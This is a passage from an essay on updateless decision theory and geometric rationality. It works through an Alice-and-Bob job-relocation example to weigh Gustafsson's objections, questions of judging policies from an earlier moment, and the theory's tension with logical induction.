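| Favour Alice after heads, equal shares after tails | 0.675 | 0.375 | 0.253 |
| Equal shares after heads, favour Bob after tails | 0.375 | 0.675 | 0.253 |
| Favour Alice after heads and Bob after tails | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.3025 |

A group that re-optimizes follows the plan in the top row, although both people expect more from the plan in the bottom row. The argument applies to any agent that treats each later choice as if the rest of the decision tree had never existed. Updateless agents instead adopt the bottom plan before the toss and carry it out. Gustafsson accepts that a resolute form of the view avoids his result in this case.

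He has two further objections to the resolute form. One is that after heads, it means knowingly favouring Alice over Bob, who is worse off. This is a serious problem for prioritarians, who want to help the worse off. It is less serious for a couple who want a fair agreement about their prospects, since Bob had the same chance of being favoured.

His other objection does apply to updateless agents. They have to judge policies from some earlier moment, and it is hard to say which. Garrabrant imagines that Alice and Bob never discussed a fallback. They accept the job, the funding disappears overnight, and they ask what they would have decided if they had thought about it in advance. In his example they choose Atlanta, but the answer depends on which earlier moment they judge from. Suppose that a year earlier, a coin toss decided whether a job would open up for Bob or for Alice. Hers would certainly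 have taken them to Chicago, which is worth 1 to her and 0.2 to him. The coin favoured Bob, whose job then had its 80% chance.

| Fallback if Bob's job falls through | Product, judged after the toss | Product, judged before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.3024 | 0.3536 |
| Boston | 0.2880 | 0.3770 |

If they judge from before the toss, Alice's possible luck in Chicago counts too, and they should go to Boston. Gustafsson considers judging from each agent's first choice, but then two people who each make one of the later choices can together lower everyone's expectations again. Judging from the beginning of time avoids that but requires expectations for people who might never have existed.

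Updateless agents also disagree about what counts as a gain. In *Geometric UDT*, Demski measures each hypothesis's gain relative to what it would get if the agent updated. The same rule, applied with Alice and Bob as the parties, rules out the Atlanta policy, because it gives Bob 0.84 and he would get 0.96 if they re-optimized.

### Loyalty to a policy and the trader's test

Under the logical induction criterion, a market can lose any finite amount, so by that standard a couple who lose two cents once have done nothing wrong. They would fail only if new job prospects kept coming up and they kept swapping back and forth. Even then, one can't identify the mistake from the dealer's takings, because he also gets a cent each time from the updateless couple, who get a better fallback in return. The other couple get nothing for their money. To see the difference, one has to know how each couple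 rank whole policies.

A trader also exploits differences between an agent's prices on different days, but an agent that chooses a single policy for all circumstances makes only one choice. In a discussion of Garrabrant's 2022 comment, another contributor saw this as a gap in the theory. He thought that expected utility theory updates when it shouldn't, but that pure updatelessness has no concept of coherence, so neither can refute the other. Geometric rationality doesn't fill the gap, because it doesn't specify a class of traders that an agent must withstand.

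It also puts no limit on how much an agent can lose through loyalty. Suppose a dishonest recruiter invents a California job before every move the couple make, and they always give it an 80% chance. They will choose Atlanta every time, and Bob will keep giving up Boston for prospects that were never real. An agent whose beliefs met the logical induction criterion would eventually stop believing the recruiter, but that protection comes from the theory of belief.

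The two theories are also in tension. A logical inductor trusts its later prices more than its earlier ones, and its prices on the first few days can be almost arbitrary. An updateless agent that judged its policies by those early prices would be relying on noise. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, wrote in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom* that his original version used expected utility for mathematical uncertainty only as a placeholder. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had found the right replacement.

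Lasting changes of value fall outside the definition, which holds both the utility functions and their weights fixed. If Alice comes to love Boston, the definition allows the couple's policy either to follow her new taste or to ignore it. An updateless nobleman would give his land to the peasants at fifty because his policy at twenty required it, even though his values had since changed. The theory would not show that he was wrong to change.

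The closest thing to a rule of revision in Garrabrant's posts is a rule for beliefs. Geometric maximization yields Bayes' rule when an agent observes something, and leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged when it observes nothing. If the same rule applied to the weights on a person's values, any change without new evidence would count as irrational, including that of the smoker whose craving fades into aversion. Garrabrant doesn't extend the rule to values. When a reader praised the posts for their solid theoretical grounding, Garrabrant replied that he had delayed publishing them in the hope of developing some, then gave up and posted the ideas as they were.
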